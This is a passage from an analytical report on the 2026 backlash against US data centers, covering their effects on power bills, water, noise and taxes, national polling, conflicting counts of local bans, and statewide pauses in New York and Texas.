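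NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, cites the EPRI estimate as evidence that the fear of higher bills is mistaken. The estimate is too limited to show this, because the study period ends just before prices jumped in the region with the strongest evidence of harm.

PJM Interconnection runs the power grid and wholesale market in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. To ensure enough capacity when demand peaks, it holds auctions that set how much power plants are paid to be available in a future year. The price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026). It was $269.92 for the following year and between $325 and $334 in the three auctions since, all of which had a temporary price cap.

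For a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak (an invented but plausible figure), this raises the monthly cost of capacity from less than $3 to about $30. Many households pay less than $30 because, as PJM (2026) notes, utilities don't pay the auction price for supply from their own plants or separate contracts.

PJM's independent market monitor calculates what the auctions would have cost without data centers. Utility Dive reports that, by this measure, data centers account for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total cost of the last four main auctions. It also reports that $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction was for unfinished data centers. Households could therefore be paying for forecast demand, as in the third row of the table, and some of the forecasts will probably be wrong.

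Capacity is only one part of the wholesale bill. PJM's total wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 for which figures were available by August, and data center load made up 9% of those costs (Howland 2026, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far*). High bills therefore had other large causes, even in PJM.

Most of the disagreement between these studies comes from the years and places they cover. The first high price for capacity took effect in June 2025, but the EPRI data stop in 2024. PJM's latest auction also set a single price for its whole territory, so a household in a state with few data centers faces the same capacity price as one in Virginia. A study that compares states will miss most of the effect of data centers on that price. Watten and colleagues tested for effects on neighboring states and found nothing significant, but their highway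 measure worked very poorly in that test.

Local comparisons have a similar problem. A Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in electricity rates in some counties after their first data center arrived, according to the energy consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026). But Rutgers researchers (2026) point out that utilities usually set residential rates for a whole service territory, so people in the next town may pay as much as people beside the data center.

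*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University, reports that average electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose faster than inflation in 2025. It attributes the increase to a mix of regional causes rather than growing demand alone.

The evidence suggests that until 2024 most utilities had enough spare capacity that new data centers did little harm to other customers and may have helped them. Since 2025, data centers appear to have raised costs in PJM, where demand is growing faster than supply. The EPRI study cautions that supply limits could reverse its result, citing a backlog of gas turbines, scarce transformers, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Goldman Sachs expects the AI buildout to raise electricity costs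 by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028.

As a partial remedy, PJM has proposed that from June 2027, new customers of 50 MW or more that don't bring their own power supply would have to cut their use when the grid is short. PJM would also stop buying capacity for them. Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, welcomes the plan on behalf of an Illinois consumer group but warns that it needs help from the states and federal approval. Transmission costs are a separate dispute. Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*, reports that consumer advocates from five states complained in July that a federal order on large customers in PJM didn't address who pays for grid upgrades.

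### Water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the cooling system must move outdoors. Evaporative cooling does this by evaporating water, the way sweat cools skin. Dry cooling uses fans and radiators, sometimes with refrigeration, and recirculates the same water through closed pipes.

A 100 MW data center would evaporate at most about 3.6 million liters of water a day for cooling. That figure assumes the site runs at full power all day and loses all its heat by evaporation. It would then give off 8.64 trillion joules a day, and each liter absorbs about 2.4 million joules as it evaporates. Cooling towers also have to drain some water to keep minerals from building up, which can add another quarter or more.

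A typical American household uses about 1,100 liters of water a day, so the water that evaporates at the site would supply around 3,300 homes. The same site uses as much electricity as roughly 100,000 homes. Measured in households, a data center's electricity use is therefore far larger than its water use, even with the kind of cooling that uses the most water.

A dry-cooled site uses almost no water for cooling once the pipes are full. Developers often offer this design in response to complaints about water, and it solves most of the local problem. But it usually needs more electricity, especially on hot days, and some power plants evaporate water too. The design may satisfy a town worried about its wells, but households have less reason to welcome it if they are worried about their electricity bills.

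Many sites combine the two methods and evaporate water only in hot weather. Yearly averages can then be misleading, and a small town would do better to ask for the peak daily demand. If a 100 MW site evaporated 3.6 million liters a day on 60 hot days and nothing on the others, its average would be about 590,000 liters a day. But the town's pipes and wells would have to supply the full 3.6 million on the hottest days, when residents also use the most water.

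### Noise and exhaust

Cooling fans make most of a data center's everyday noise, and they run at night too. Neighbors often complain about a low hum rather than loudness. Low-pitched sound travels farther than high-pitched sound and passes more easily through walls. Noise rules commonly use a decibel scale that gives low-pitched sound less weight, because human ears are less sensitive to it. So a data center can meet the legal limit and still keep people awake.

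Developers can install quieter fans, build sound walls or move the equipment away from homes. Over open ground, doubling the distance from a single source lowers its sound by only about 6 decibels, and people usually need a drop of about 10 decibels to hear it as half as loud.

Exhaust is a smaller problem at most sites but a much bigger one at a few. Backup diesel generators emit nitrogen oxides and fine soot, which harm the lungs. The industry reasonably replies that these generators run only during tests and power failures. But some sites, such as Colossus 2, run gas turbines all day until they get a grid connection, so their neighbors in effect live next to a power plant.

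The two sides may also quote very different emissions figures for the same generators. An air permit is usually based on the most the engines could emit in the hours allowed, and they normally run for far fewer hours.

### Land, taxes and jobs

*Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Radde, 2026) counts more than 1,500 new data centers in development, most of them in rural areas, particularly in the South and Midwest. Earlier data centers were more often in cities. A rural data center may replace farmland, and it puts an industrial building near people who may have moved there to get away from such buildings. According to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Not in my backyard*, many residents of Saline, Michigan, opposed a $16 billion data center for Oracle and OpenAI partly because they feared losing farmland.

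Data centers have some advantages over other large developments. They bring little traffic once built and, unlike new housing, don't fill the local schools. But the main argument for them is tax revenue, which depends on how much tax the developer has to pay.

Many states exempt data center computers from sales tax. At a hypothetical 6% rate, taxing $20 billion of computers would raise $1.2 billion, plus more each time the owner replaced them. Supporters answer that the state isn't giving up this money, since without the exemption the developer would build somewhere else. That is plausible for any one state, but if nearly every state offers the same exemption, it no longer attracts many data centers and mostly costs states money. A county can still gain from local property taxes even when the state doesn't benefit.

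Permanent jobs are the weakest part of the industry's case. Operating a data center takes far fewer people than building one, because most of the work is keeping machines running. A factory that cost as much would normally employ many more people. Construction jobs can last for years when a developer keeps adding buildings, but many of the workers come from elsewhere and leave when the work ends.

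### Deals that hid the buyer

Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before they discuss a site. They may also apply through a newly created company and use a code name, so residents don't know whether Amazon, Meta or another company will use the site. The secrecy is meant to keep landowners from raising their prices for a rich buyer and competitors from learning where the company plans to expand.

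The secrecy makes the other complaints harder to settle. If residents don't know which company is behind a project, they can't check its promises about water against its record elsewhere. Officials who have signed a nondisclosure agreement may be unable to answer basic questions at a public meeting, which looks like collusion even when it isn't. When people learn of a project only weeks before the vote, a moratorium is one of the few tools that works fast enough. Secrecy probably led to some bans that an open process would have avoided, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

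### What Gallup and Pew asked

In a Gallup survey conducted on 2–18 March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", including 48% who were strongly opposed, and 27% favored it (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The sample was 1,000 adults, according to Bonifield, in *Americans do not want AI data centers in their backyards*. Some news reports wrongly credit the finding to the Pew Research Center.

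Gallup asked a similarly worded question about nuclear power plants, and 53% opposed having one in their area. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63% in the 25 years Gallup has asked about them. Opposition to data centers was highest in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%), where developers are planning most of the new rural sites, and lower in the East (68%) and West (63%).

Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults on 20–26 January 2026 whether data centers are mostly good or mostly bad for five things, from the environment to local tax revenue. The results, published in *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (2026), don't include a question about opposing a local site. Pew repeated the five questions with 10,548 adults from 20 July to 9 August. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that a majority in this second survey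 also said they would be uncomfortable if a new data center started operating in their area.

| Share who call data centers "mostly bad" for | All, January | All, August | Democrats, January | Republicans, January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% | 50% | 31% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% | 37% | 24% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
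| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% | 15% | 10% |

The party columns include people who lean toward each party. Views about life near a data center changed the most over the six months. In January, more people still called data centers good than bad for local jobs (25% to 15%) and tax revenue (23% to 12%), so the economic argument persuaded some of them.

More information doesn't seem to win people over to data centers. In Pew's January survey, the people who had heard the most about them were also the most negative. Of those who had heard a lot, 67% called data centers mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. Perhaps people learn about data centers mainly from news of local fights over them. Lack of knowledge may still explain some of the opposition. Few people know that they live near a data center, and CBS News' June poll *More oppose than favor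 data centers in their area* reports that most Americans feel they don't know a lot about data centers, and that this contributes to their unease.

### Opposition in both parties

Majorities in both parties oppose a local data center. In Gallup's March survey, 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans were against one. Among Democrats, 56% were strongly opposed, compared with 39% of Republicans.

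Later polls also found more opposition among Democrats than Republicans, but the gap varied. In mid-August, a Heatmap Pro poll of 2,045 registered voters found 75% opposed to a data center near their community, according to TechRadar. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 percentage points among Republicans, 75 among Democrats, and 63 among rural voters, who have been moving toward the Republicans. A Politico/Public First poll in July found much less opposition. In that poll, 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Donald Trump's opposed development within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. Together, the polls suggest that opposition crosses party lines, though it is not equally strong in both parties.

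Electricity bills divide Democrats and Republicans less than the environment does. In Pew's January survey, the gap between the parties was 11 points on home energy costs and 19 on the environment. In another Pew survey, in May, 43% of Americans called data centers a major reason for rising power bills, with similar shares in both parties (*43 percent of Americans blame data centers as a major reason*). A local politician of either party can therefore campaign on electricity bills without taking a side on climate policy.

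### Objections to AI and objections to any large site

In April, Gallup asked opponents in a separate web survey to explain their view in their own words. Half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, and about one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land. A similar share mentioned economic harm, such as higher utility bills. Most of the other reasons were about AI itself.

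Most of what opponents say would apply to any big industrial site. A large factory can also be noisy, replace farmland and get a tax break, and an aluminum smelter that used as much electricity as a data center would put similar pressure on electricity bills. Data centers are unusual mainly because they both use a great deal of power and provide few jobs for their cost, as do cryptocurrency mines.

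Developers can answer a complaint about noise with quieter fans, and a complaint about bills with a contract that covers the cost. But a quieter building won't change the mind of someone who objects to AI itself, perhaps because they expect it to take their job.

Local laws probably understate residents' objections to AI itself, because a town would struggle to defend a law in court on the grounds that residents dislike AI. Lysander's law, for example, cites noise and demand for energy, cooling and water.

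## From 300 to more than 500 local bans, June to August 2026

Local governments turned residents' objections into law much faster in the summer of 2026 than before. In late June, The Information published an investigation listing more than 300 cities and counties with temporary or permanent bans on data centers, and more than 75 considering one. By the start of August, its count of places with bans was above 500.

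The Information estimated that the June bans covered more than 80,000 square miles, home to more than 20 million people. That is a little over 2% of US land, an area about the size of Kansas, and about 6% of the population. If the later bans covered similar areas on average, 500 bans would cover less than 4% of the land. The share of usable sites under a ban could be quite different, because most land has no large power supply nearby.

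### Adding up the rise

July's votes added more than 150 bans to the 300, which leaves the sum about 50 short of 500. Rounding may explain the gap, because each figure is a minimum. For example, 340 bans in late June and 165 more in July would total 505. The Information may also have found older bans after it published its first list, because it works from thousands of legal documents and news reports, and some small towns are slow to put their records online.

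The June total may include expired bans, while the August total covers only active ones. The Information described the June list as places that "have enacted" a ban, and *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) describes the same list as bans since 2023, the vast majority of them from 2026. If some had already ended, fewer than 300 were in force in June, and July's votes explain even less of the rise. The totals support the claim that more than 150 places banned data centers in July, but they don't show that 200 did so in five weeks.

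### Seven other counts

At least seven other organizations published national totals in 2026, ranging from 54 to nearly 700. Heatmap, an energy and climate news site, sells a database that it updates daily from local news, its own sources and regular calls to all 3,100-plus US counties. Interconnected, an investor's newsletter, reports totals from a public dashboard that the writer's team built with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The National League of Cities, which represents local governments, has its own tracker. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published a count that S&P Global (2026) reported.

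*Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) provides a count for GatherGov, a company that sells monitoring of local government meetings. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) analyzes data from FracTracker Alliance, which maps energy and data center projects. *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (Denver7, 2026) reports the most recent total, which comes from the broadcaster Scripps.

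| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnected Capital | April | 55 | Active moratoriums |
| The Information | Late June | Over 300 | Temporary and permanent bans enacted |
| Bipartisan Policy Center | 29 July | 54 | Local moratoriums |
| The Information | Start of August | Over 500 | Active temporary and permanent bans |
| Interconnected Capital | Early August | 183 | Active moratoriums, apparently including two statewide pauses |
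| Heatmap | By 10 August | Over 530 | Restrictive local laws, in 42 states |
| National League of Cities | Summer | 76 | Moratoriums and bans attempted or adopted |
| FracTracker | August | Nearly 700 | Bans, moratoriums, zoning updates and other limits, 84% of them enacted |
| GatherGov | 10 September | 632 | Places that had taken a formal step since January |
| Scripps | 7 October | Nearly 500 | Places that had passed a moratorium or ban |

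The largest totals include restrictions as well as bans. Earlier in the year, Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* counted just over 60 places with "some form of moratorium or restrictive ordinance." A list that includes noise limits and setbacks should be much longer than a list of bans alone, so Heatmap's August total doesn't confirm The Information's, even though the two are close.

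The two lists are also hard to reconcile on timing. According to The Next Web, Heatmap found nearly 190 new laws after 1 June. If The Information is right that more than 150 bans passed in July, fewer than 40 of Heatmap's laws could come from June and early August combined. It seems likely that Heatmap missed some bans or that The Information used a looser definition of a ban, though bans may have been that concentrated in July.

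Other totals are inflated because they include proposals. GatherGov reported in its headline that 632 jurisdictions "hit pause", but only 270 had adopted a moratorium and another 25 had extended one. In most of the others, a council had introduced an ordinance or told its staff to study one. GatherGov used a language model to sort the discussions into stages, and the counts for each stage add up to more than 632, so some places probably appear twice. The National League of Cities also counts attempts, including a moratorium that the city council of Cheyenne, Wyoming, voted down.

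Counts for North Carolina differ because some include measures that cover other kinds of facilities or are no longer in force. TradesmenUp, a company blog, cites a newspaper count of 34 counties and municipalities with data center moratoriums in early September. An independent tracker logged 40 measures in the state because it also included those on cryptocurrency mines and battery storage, and only 32 of the 40 were still active. In April, Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* list also included measures on other facilities and measures no longer in force.

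The smallest totals are incomplete. According to Route Fifty, Georgia Tech researchers found almost 40 local moratoriums in Georgia alone, more than half of the National League of Cities' total for the whole country. The Bipartisan Policy Center's count of 54 is close to Interconnected Capital's April count, so it may come from an older list. GatherGov follows about 9,700 of the nearly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships in the United States. It also started in January, so it leaves out bans from 2025 unless a government renewed or discussed them again.

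Only two of the August and September counts can be limited to adopted local moratoriums, and they give about 180 and 295. The Information's total is far higher, perhaps because it searched more thoroughly and included small townships that other trackers would miss. Scripps's total of nearly 500 in October supports the higher figure, unless Scripps relied on The Information's list. It is safe to say that about 300 places had adopted a ban by the end of the summer. More than 500 is plausible but depends mostly on one subscription tracker.

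### Mostly in the Midwest and South, and mostly near cities

More than 400 of the 500 bans were in the Midwest and South, according to Tech Brew's *Data center states are banning data centers*, and those two regions are also building the most data centers. Nearly three-quarters of July's bans were in southern states such as Georgia and Florida. Ohio and Michigan had led Bommarito's list in April, so the bans seem to have spread south over the summer.

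It is hard to confirm from state counts how many southern places acted in July. If three-quarters of the month's 150 bans were in the South, that would be roughly 110. Georgia had almost 40 moratoriums in total, some of them from 2025, and North Carolina had 28 in early August. GatherGov counted 37 Florida places in a formal process by September, many of which hadn't adopted anything. Even if all of these dated from July, the three states would account for only about 105. Either many of July's bans were in other southern states, or The Information found a large number that the state lists missed.

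A state's rank also depends on the counting method. On GatherGov's list, Georgia comes first with 45 places in a formal process, followed by North Carolina with 39, Florida with 37, Wisconsin with 36 and New Jersey with 33. New Jersey's position is odd because state law forbids nearly all construction pauses. Many of its 33 places may be studying measures they can't legally adopt, or may end up with ordinary zoning rules. Ohio isn't among the leaders that Adhikari names, perhaps because GatherGov mostly follows cities and counties, and townships have passed many of the Midwest's bans.

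Only 25% of the nearly 700 measures in FracTracker's data were in rural areas, yet developers plan to put two-thirds of new data centers there. Tilton suggests this is partly because cities have hosted data centers for decades, while rural construction is only starting. Rural opponents may also have no local newspaper to report on a project. In June, rural areas had 27% of the Facebook groups that opposed data centers, close to their share of the measures.

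The contrast is weaker than it looks. Tilton uses a federal definition that classifies whole counties, so a farming town like Lysander, near Syracuse, counts as metropolitan because it shares a county with a city. Rural counties also hold only about 14% of Americans, so they have passed more measures per resident than metropolitan ones. But if most new projects are going to places with few bans, the national total of bans overstates how many projects will run into one.

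### A county, a Texas city and California

Most of the new measures are pauses. In early August, Aton (2026) wrote in *Coming to a county near you* that most states had at least one, and that officials had designed them mainly to allow time to write development standards.

In the summer, Montgomery County, Maryland, a large suburban county next to Washington, DC, unanimously approved an 18-month moratorium on large data centers. The moratorium applies to any facility or group of facilities that draws at least 25 MW, half of New York State's threshold. Council members wanted to wait for state and county studies, and one, Evan Glass, mentioned the Potomac River and electricity rates.

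According to S&P Global, the moratorium covers every project that doesn't yet have a building permit. That is unusually strict, because building permits are among the last approvals a developer gets. A company that has bought land and spent years on zoning and engineering could still have to wait.

San Marcos, Texas, went further in June, when its council voted 4–3 to ban data centers in every zoning district, citing the strain on water and energy. Nobody had proposed one inside the city, but at least two were proposed just outside it in unincorporated Hays County, where the city's zoning doesn't apply. The ban therefore didn't stop the projects that residents were most likely to be worried about.

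Trackers disagree even about permanent bans. The National League of Cities listed only three, in Monterey Park, California; St. Charles, Missouri; and Marshall County, Indiana. But Bommarito recorded Marshall County's 2025 measure as a two-year pause, and the list omits San Marcos and a permanent ban in Jackson County, Florida, that Adhikari mentions. Permanent bans still appear to be a small minority, though there are clearly more than three.

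*California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 22 October 2026) reports that local governments in California had passed or proposed at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans since June. The count, from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, includes proposals and resolutions that may have no legal force. Oakland's city council unanimously approved a 45-day moratorium in the first half of October, the fourth in the Bay Area, and San Francisco approved a similar one.

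Los Angeles County's supervisors postponed a vote on a permanent ban on hyperscale data centers in unincorporated areas after an overwhelming volume of public comment. Santa Clara considered a moratorium while moving ahead with stricter rules on water and air pollution. Monterey Park voters approved a permanent ban in June with 88% support, and only another public vote can undo it. The city council had sent the question to voters because it expected a public vote to be harder to challenge in court than an ordinance passed by five council members.

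California's numbers can change quickly because its urgency moratoriums initially last only 45 days. A ban adopted in October may be counted one month and not the next if the city doesn't vote to extend it. Bans in dense cities such as San Francisco and Oakland also rule out few sites that could have held a very large AI data center.

### Why so many passed in July

More than 150 bans in a month is about five a day. Bommarito's list had about 130 new entries for the first four months of 2026, or roughly 33 a month, and some of those were proposals.

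Many of the bans took months to prepare. Local governments rarely discussed data center moratoriums in mid-2025, but GatherGov found more than 100 mentions a month in their meetings in early 2026 and more than 800 by the summer. Usually residents ask for a moratorium, a council member proposes one, and then staff study it. Adhikari writes that the subject often comes up 6 to 12 months before an ordinance takes effect. July's votes may therefore partly reflect complaints from the winter and spring.

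Many councils passed July's bans in emergency meetings, according to The Information. Lysander followed its ordinary procedure, with notices and a hearing, and took three weeks, which is fast by normal standards. A council that can skip some of those steps can act on a rumor of a project before the developer files anything.

Local governments also borrowed from each other. El Monte, California, used neighboring Montebello's 45-day ordinance as a template, and commissioners in Gilchrist County, Florida, asked their attorney to look into a permanent ban like Jackson County's. Residents of Clinton, Iowa, cited a one-year moratorium in Denver, two states away. Copying an ordinance saves a small town most of the legal work, and residents can point to another community that has already acted.

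GatherGov found direct references of this kind in 88 of the 1,030 places where moratoriums came up, but officials can copy a text without mentioning it on the record. Adhikari calls Florida the "cleanest natural experiment" in copying because it went from almost no discussion to 37 places in a formal process within months, many of them in adjacent counties. That pattern is weak evidence of copying, since neighboring counties also share power lines, local news and developers looking for land, and could all react to the same proposals independently.

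Some local governments adopted moratoriums before anyone had proposed a data center within their borders. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives several examples. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium in June after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in Hermantown, across the state line in Minnesota. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month pause on 30 June. Harpersville, Alabama, had received no proposal when it adopted a six-month moratorium on 3 August, but developers had approached towns nearby.

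Adhikari argues that governments acting before they receive an application tend to choose short pauses, while those with an active application are more likely to choose a permanent ban. This is reasonable because a town facing a project has less time to write rules. But there are many exceptions, including San Marcos and Independence County, Arkansas. Neither had an application, and Independence County cited its limited water supply when it banned data centers through 2031.

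Madison County, Arkansas, also had no known project when it became the fifth county in the state to adopt a three-year moratorium, Platt (2026) reported in *MAP* in August. These Arkansas moratoriums are legally ambitious because they are longer than the Tahoe halt, which lasted about 32 months.

None of the national totals separates bans with a pending project from those without one. The difference matters for construction because a ban adopted before any project is proposed delays nothing at first. It removes a possible site, but one that developers may never have wanted. This may help explain the finding in the title of an October Tom's Hardware article, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*.

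### New bans, extensions and expiries after August

Local governments kept passing bans after July, but probably more slowly. Strisker, a site that follows local regulation, listed eight new moratoriums in its weekly briefing for 14–18 September. That pace would give about 35 a month, less than a quarter of July's total, though the briefing may have missed some. The same week's news included Kentucky's first permanent ban, in Woodford County. North Carolina's total rose from 28 to 34 during August, with Greensboro adding a 180-day moratorium.

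Older bans were reaching their end dates. GatherGov found 25 places that extended a moratorium in 2026, five that repealed one and only three that let one expire. DeKalb County, Georgia, extended its moratorium again, to March 2027, and Clayton County's ran through December 2026. Some councils now put extensions on the consent agenda, a list of routine items they approve together without debate. Olive Branch, Mississippi, repealed its moratorium almost immediately after a developer sued.

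The count of three expiries is almost certainly too low. By April, Bommarito's much smaller list already had 50 entries that had expired or that governments had replaced, rescinded or never put into effect. A moratorium can expire without a vote, so a company that searches meeting records will often miss it. The total in any tracker that adds new bans without checking their end dates will slowly rise, even if the number in force is falling.

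Scripps's total of nearly 500, from 7 October, appears to be the latest national count as of early December. It is slightly lower than The Information's figure for the start of August, but the organizations counted separately, so the difference doesn't show a decline.

At September's pace of eight a week, local governments would have added about 140 bans between the start of August and early December. About a quarter of the pauses in Bommarito's sample lasted six months or less. If the same was true of the 300 bans on The Information's June list, about 75 would have ended by late December unless extended. Many one-year pauses from 2025 would also have ended, along with the shortest ones from July. On these rough assumptions, The Information's total would still be near or modestly above 500 in December, unless most governments extended their pauses.

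## States and Washington step in, April to October 2026

A local ban covers one town or county, but a large data center needs state air and water permits wherever it is built. In 2026 some governors and legislators began to withhold those permits, or grid connections, statewide.

| State | Date in 2026 | Measure | What it stops | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 14 April, vetoed 24 April | Bill LD 307 | Data centers above 20 MW | 2027 |
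| New York | 4 June | Bill that passed both houses | State permits for new sites of 20 MW or more | After one year |
| New York | 14 July | Executive Order 62 | State environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | When the state finishes a study |
| Texas | 3 August | Governor's directive | New grid connections for data centers | When the state finishes an audit |
| Texas | 21 September | Governor's letter | Permits from the state environmental agency | Mid-November 2026 |
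| Oregon | 9 October | Extension of a freeze on state land | Air and water-discharge permits | 1 July 2027 |

### Maine's veto

By spring, legislators in 14 states had introduced moratorium bills, according to Stateside's *The Rise of Data Center Moratoria* (2026). Maine's LD 307, the first to pass a legislature, would have paused data centers above 20 MW until 2027 while a council studied their effects on the grid and electricity customers.

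Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill ten days later. She broadly supported the idea, but the bill had no exemption for a data center planned in the town of Jay, where a mill had closed in 2023. She said she would set up a similar council anyway. Unlike local bans, a statewide pause also stops data centers in towns that want them.

The other bills varied in length and scope. Oklahoma's would have lasted until 2029, and a Kansas bill covered only counties short of water. A Virginia bill would have barred local governments from approving rezonings or site plans for new data centers until 2028, or until utilities had met the existing requests for power. It failed, as did moratorium bills in Georgia, South Dakota and Wisconsin.

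Two states strengthened local control instead. *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026) describes a South Dakota law, passed in March, that forbids the state to override local rules on data centers. A later legislature could repeal it. Pennsylvania made local consent a condition for state permits, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). That could let towns there stop a project even though the state's courts don't let them adopt moratoriums.

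### New York's Executive Order 62

New York's legislature passed its own moratorium on 4 June. For one year, the bill would stop state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives the votes as 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium seven weeks earlier, so "First-in-the-Nation" in that title is inaccurate.

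On 14 July, before the bill had become law, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order set a higher threshold than the bill, 50 MW, and made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium in force.

The order applies to the Department of Environmental Conservation, which issues the state's air and water permits. According to ISOC LIVE's summary of the order, *New York State E.O. 62* (2026), the department must hold all applications for discretionary permits, which officials have to use judgment in granting, to build or expand a large data center. Applications that the department had found complete before 14 July can go ahead. This cutoff probably has a legal reason, because the department's deadlines for a decision generally start once an application is complete.

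The order covers sites that "consume or can consume" 50 MW (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, 2026), so it includes sites that could draw 50 MW but normally use less. Buildings on the same or adjoining land count together, so a developer can't avoid the order by dividing a campus into 40 MW pieces, but could still build a single 49 MW site. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

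The department may also refuse to treat an application as complete until the applicant states in writing whether it involves a data center. This is a sensible precaution because developers often hide who will use a site.

During the freeze, the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, must prepare a generic environmental impact statement, which covers a whole class of projects rather than a single one. The statement must address energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and the public must be able to comment and attend a hearing. The freeze lasts until the department submits its final report.

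The order also gave the state's development agency 60 days to publish a guide for towns negotiating benefits from developers, such as money for schools or energy bills. The Department of Public Service must review how transmission line owners estimate the costs of serving large customers. It must also consider a fund that could make data centers pay in advance for grid upgrades and contribute to an insurance pool, in case some of them never open. The environmental department must report within a year on whether its rules for water withdrawals need to change.

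How much time a developer loses depends on how far along its project is. The order doesn't affect local permits, so a company that still needs a rezoning can get one during the freeze and may lose little time, while a company that was about to apply for its air permit loses the whole period.

The order also reinforces some local pauses. The 300 MW proposal in Lysander is far above the threshold, so even if the town's pause ended on schedule in November, the developer would probably still be waiting for state permits.

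### Texas audits its grid queue

Texas was an unlikely place for a freeze because Governor Greg Abbott had said in November 2025 that he wanted the state to be an "epicenter of AI development", according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Gov. Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026), a reprint of a Texas Tribune article. By June 2026 he was telling regulators to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure that serves them. The chair of the state's utility commission replied in July, listing steps already under way and asking that the Legislature give the commission more authority.

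On 3 August Abbott directed the commission and ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas, to audit every data center seeking a connection. ERCOT was considering requests for about 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand, with about 90% of it for data centers (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026).

That comes to roughly 427 GW of data centers. In *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) expect the entire country to add about 62 GW in 2028. Most of the Texas requests must therefore be speculative, duplicated or planned for the distant future.

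Each project had to disclose its owners, tax breaks, expected power and water use, any power plant of its own, and its plans for handling noise and traffic. Projects that don't comply will be refused a connection. Abbott ordered that no project in the queue move forward until the audit was complete. Data centers already operating could continue, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*.

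The Business Journal (2026) reported that Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the directive "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a law instead. He had a point about its legal basis, since Abbott had acted without new legislation and set no end date. But the directive had an effect within days. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), ERCOT suspended the notices it had planned to send developers on 7 August about how it had classified their projects for Batch Zero, its first joint study of large requests.

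The audit could eventually help serious developers. If it removes enough speculative requests from the queue, ERCOT can plan for the projects that remain. Texas already had some of the necessary rules. A 2025 law requires customers of 75 MW or more to disclose information and to cut their use when the grid is short of power.

The August directive included questions about water, but the Texas Water Development Board did not join the audit until 14 September. As few as 28% of data centers had answered a mandatory state survey of their water use. Abbott told the board to penalize those that didn't report and to work with the other agencies.

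### Why the September order reached on-site gas plants

The August directive left a large gap. A data center that generates all its own electricity ("behind the meter") doesn't need a grid connection, so ERCOT has no connection request to refuse. ERCOT's grid also doesn't cover all of Texas.

On 21 September Abbott ordered the state's environmental regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), to issue "no permits sought by data center projects" until the audits were complete. A gas plant needs an air permit whether or not it connects to the grid, so the new order could stop projects that the audits couldn't.

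A post by ACOEL (2026), a professional association of environmental lawyers, calls environmental permits the "primary regulatory handholds" on these off-grid sites. They are an awkward way to regulate the sites because an air permit normally limits pollution from turbines and doesn't settle whether a county has enough water or who pays for power lines. Abbott wanted TCEQ to consider the audit's findings when reviewing later applications.

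Nearly half of the gas-plant capacity proposed in Texas would power data centers directly, according to the University of Houston Law Center's *What happens when an emerging industry decides to secede*. Before the freeze, developers could get permits quickly. TCEQ took 22 days to approve 206 gas generators, totaling 519 MW, at a data center outside San Antonio (Route Fifty's *In the West Texas oil patch, companies plan gas power plants* (2026)).

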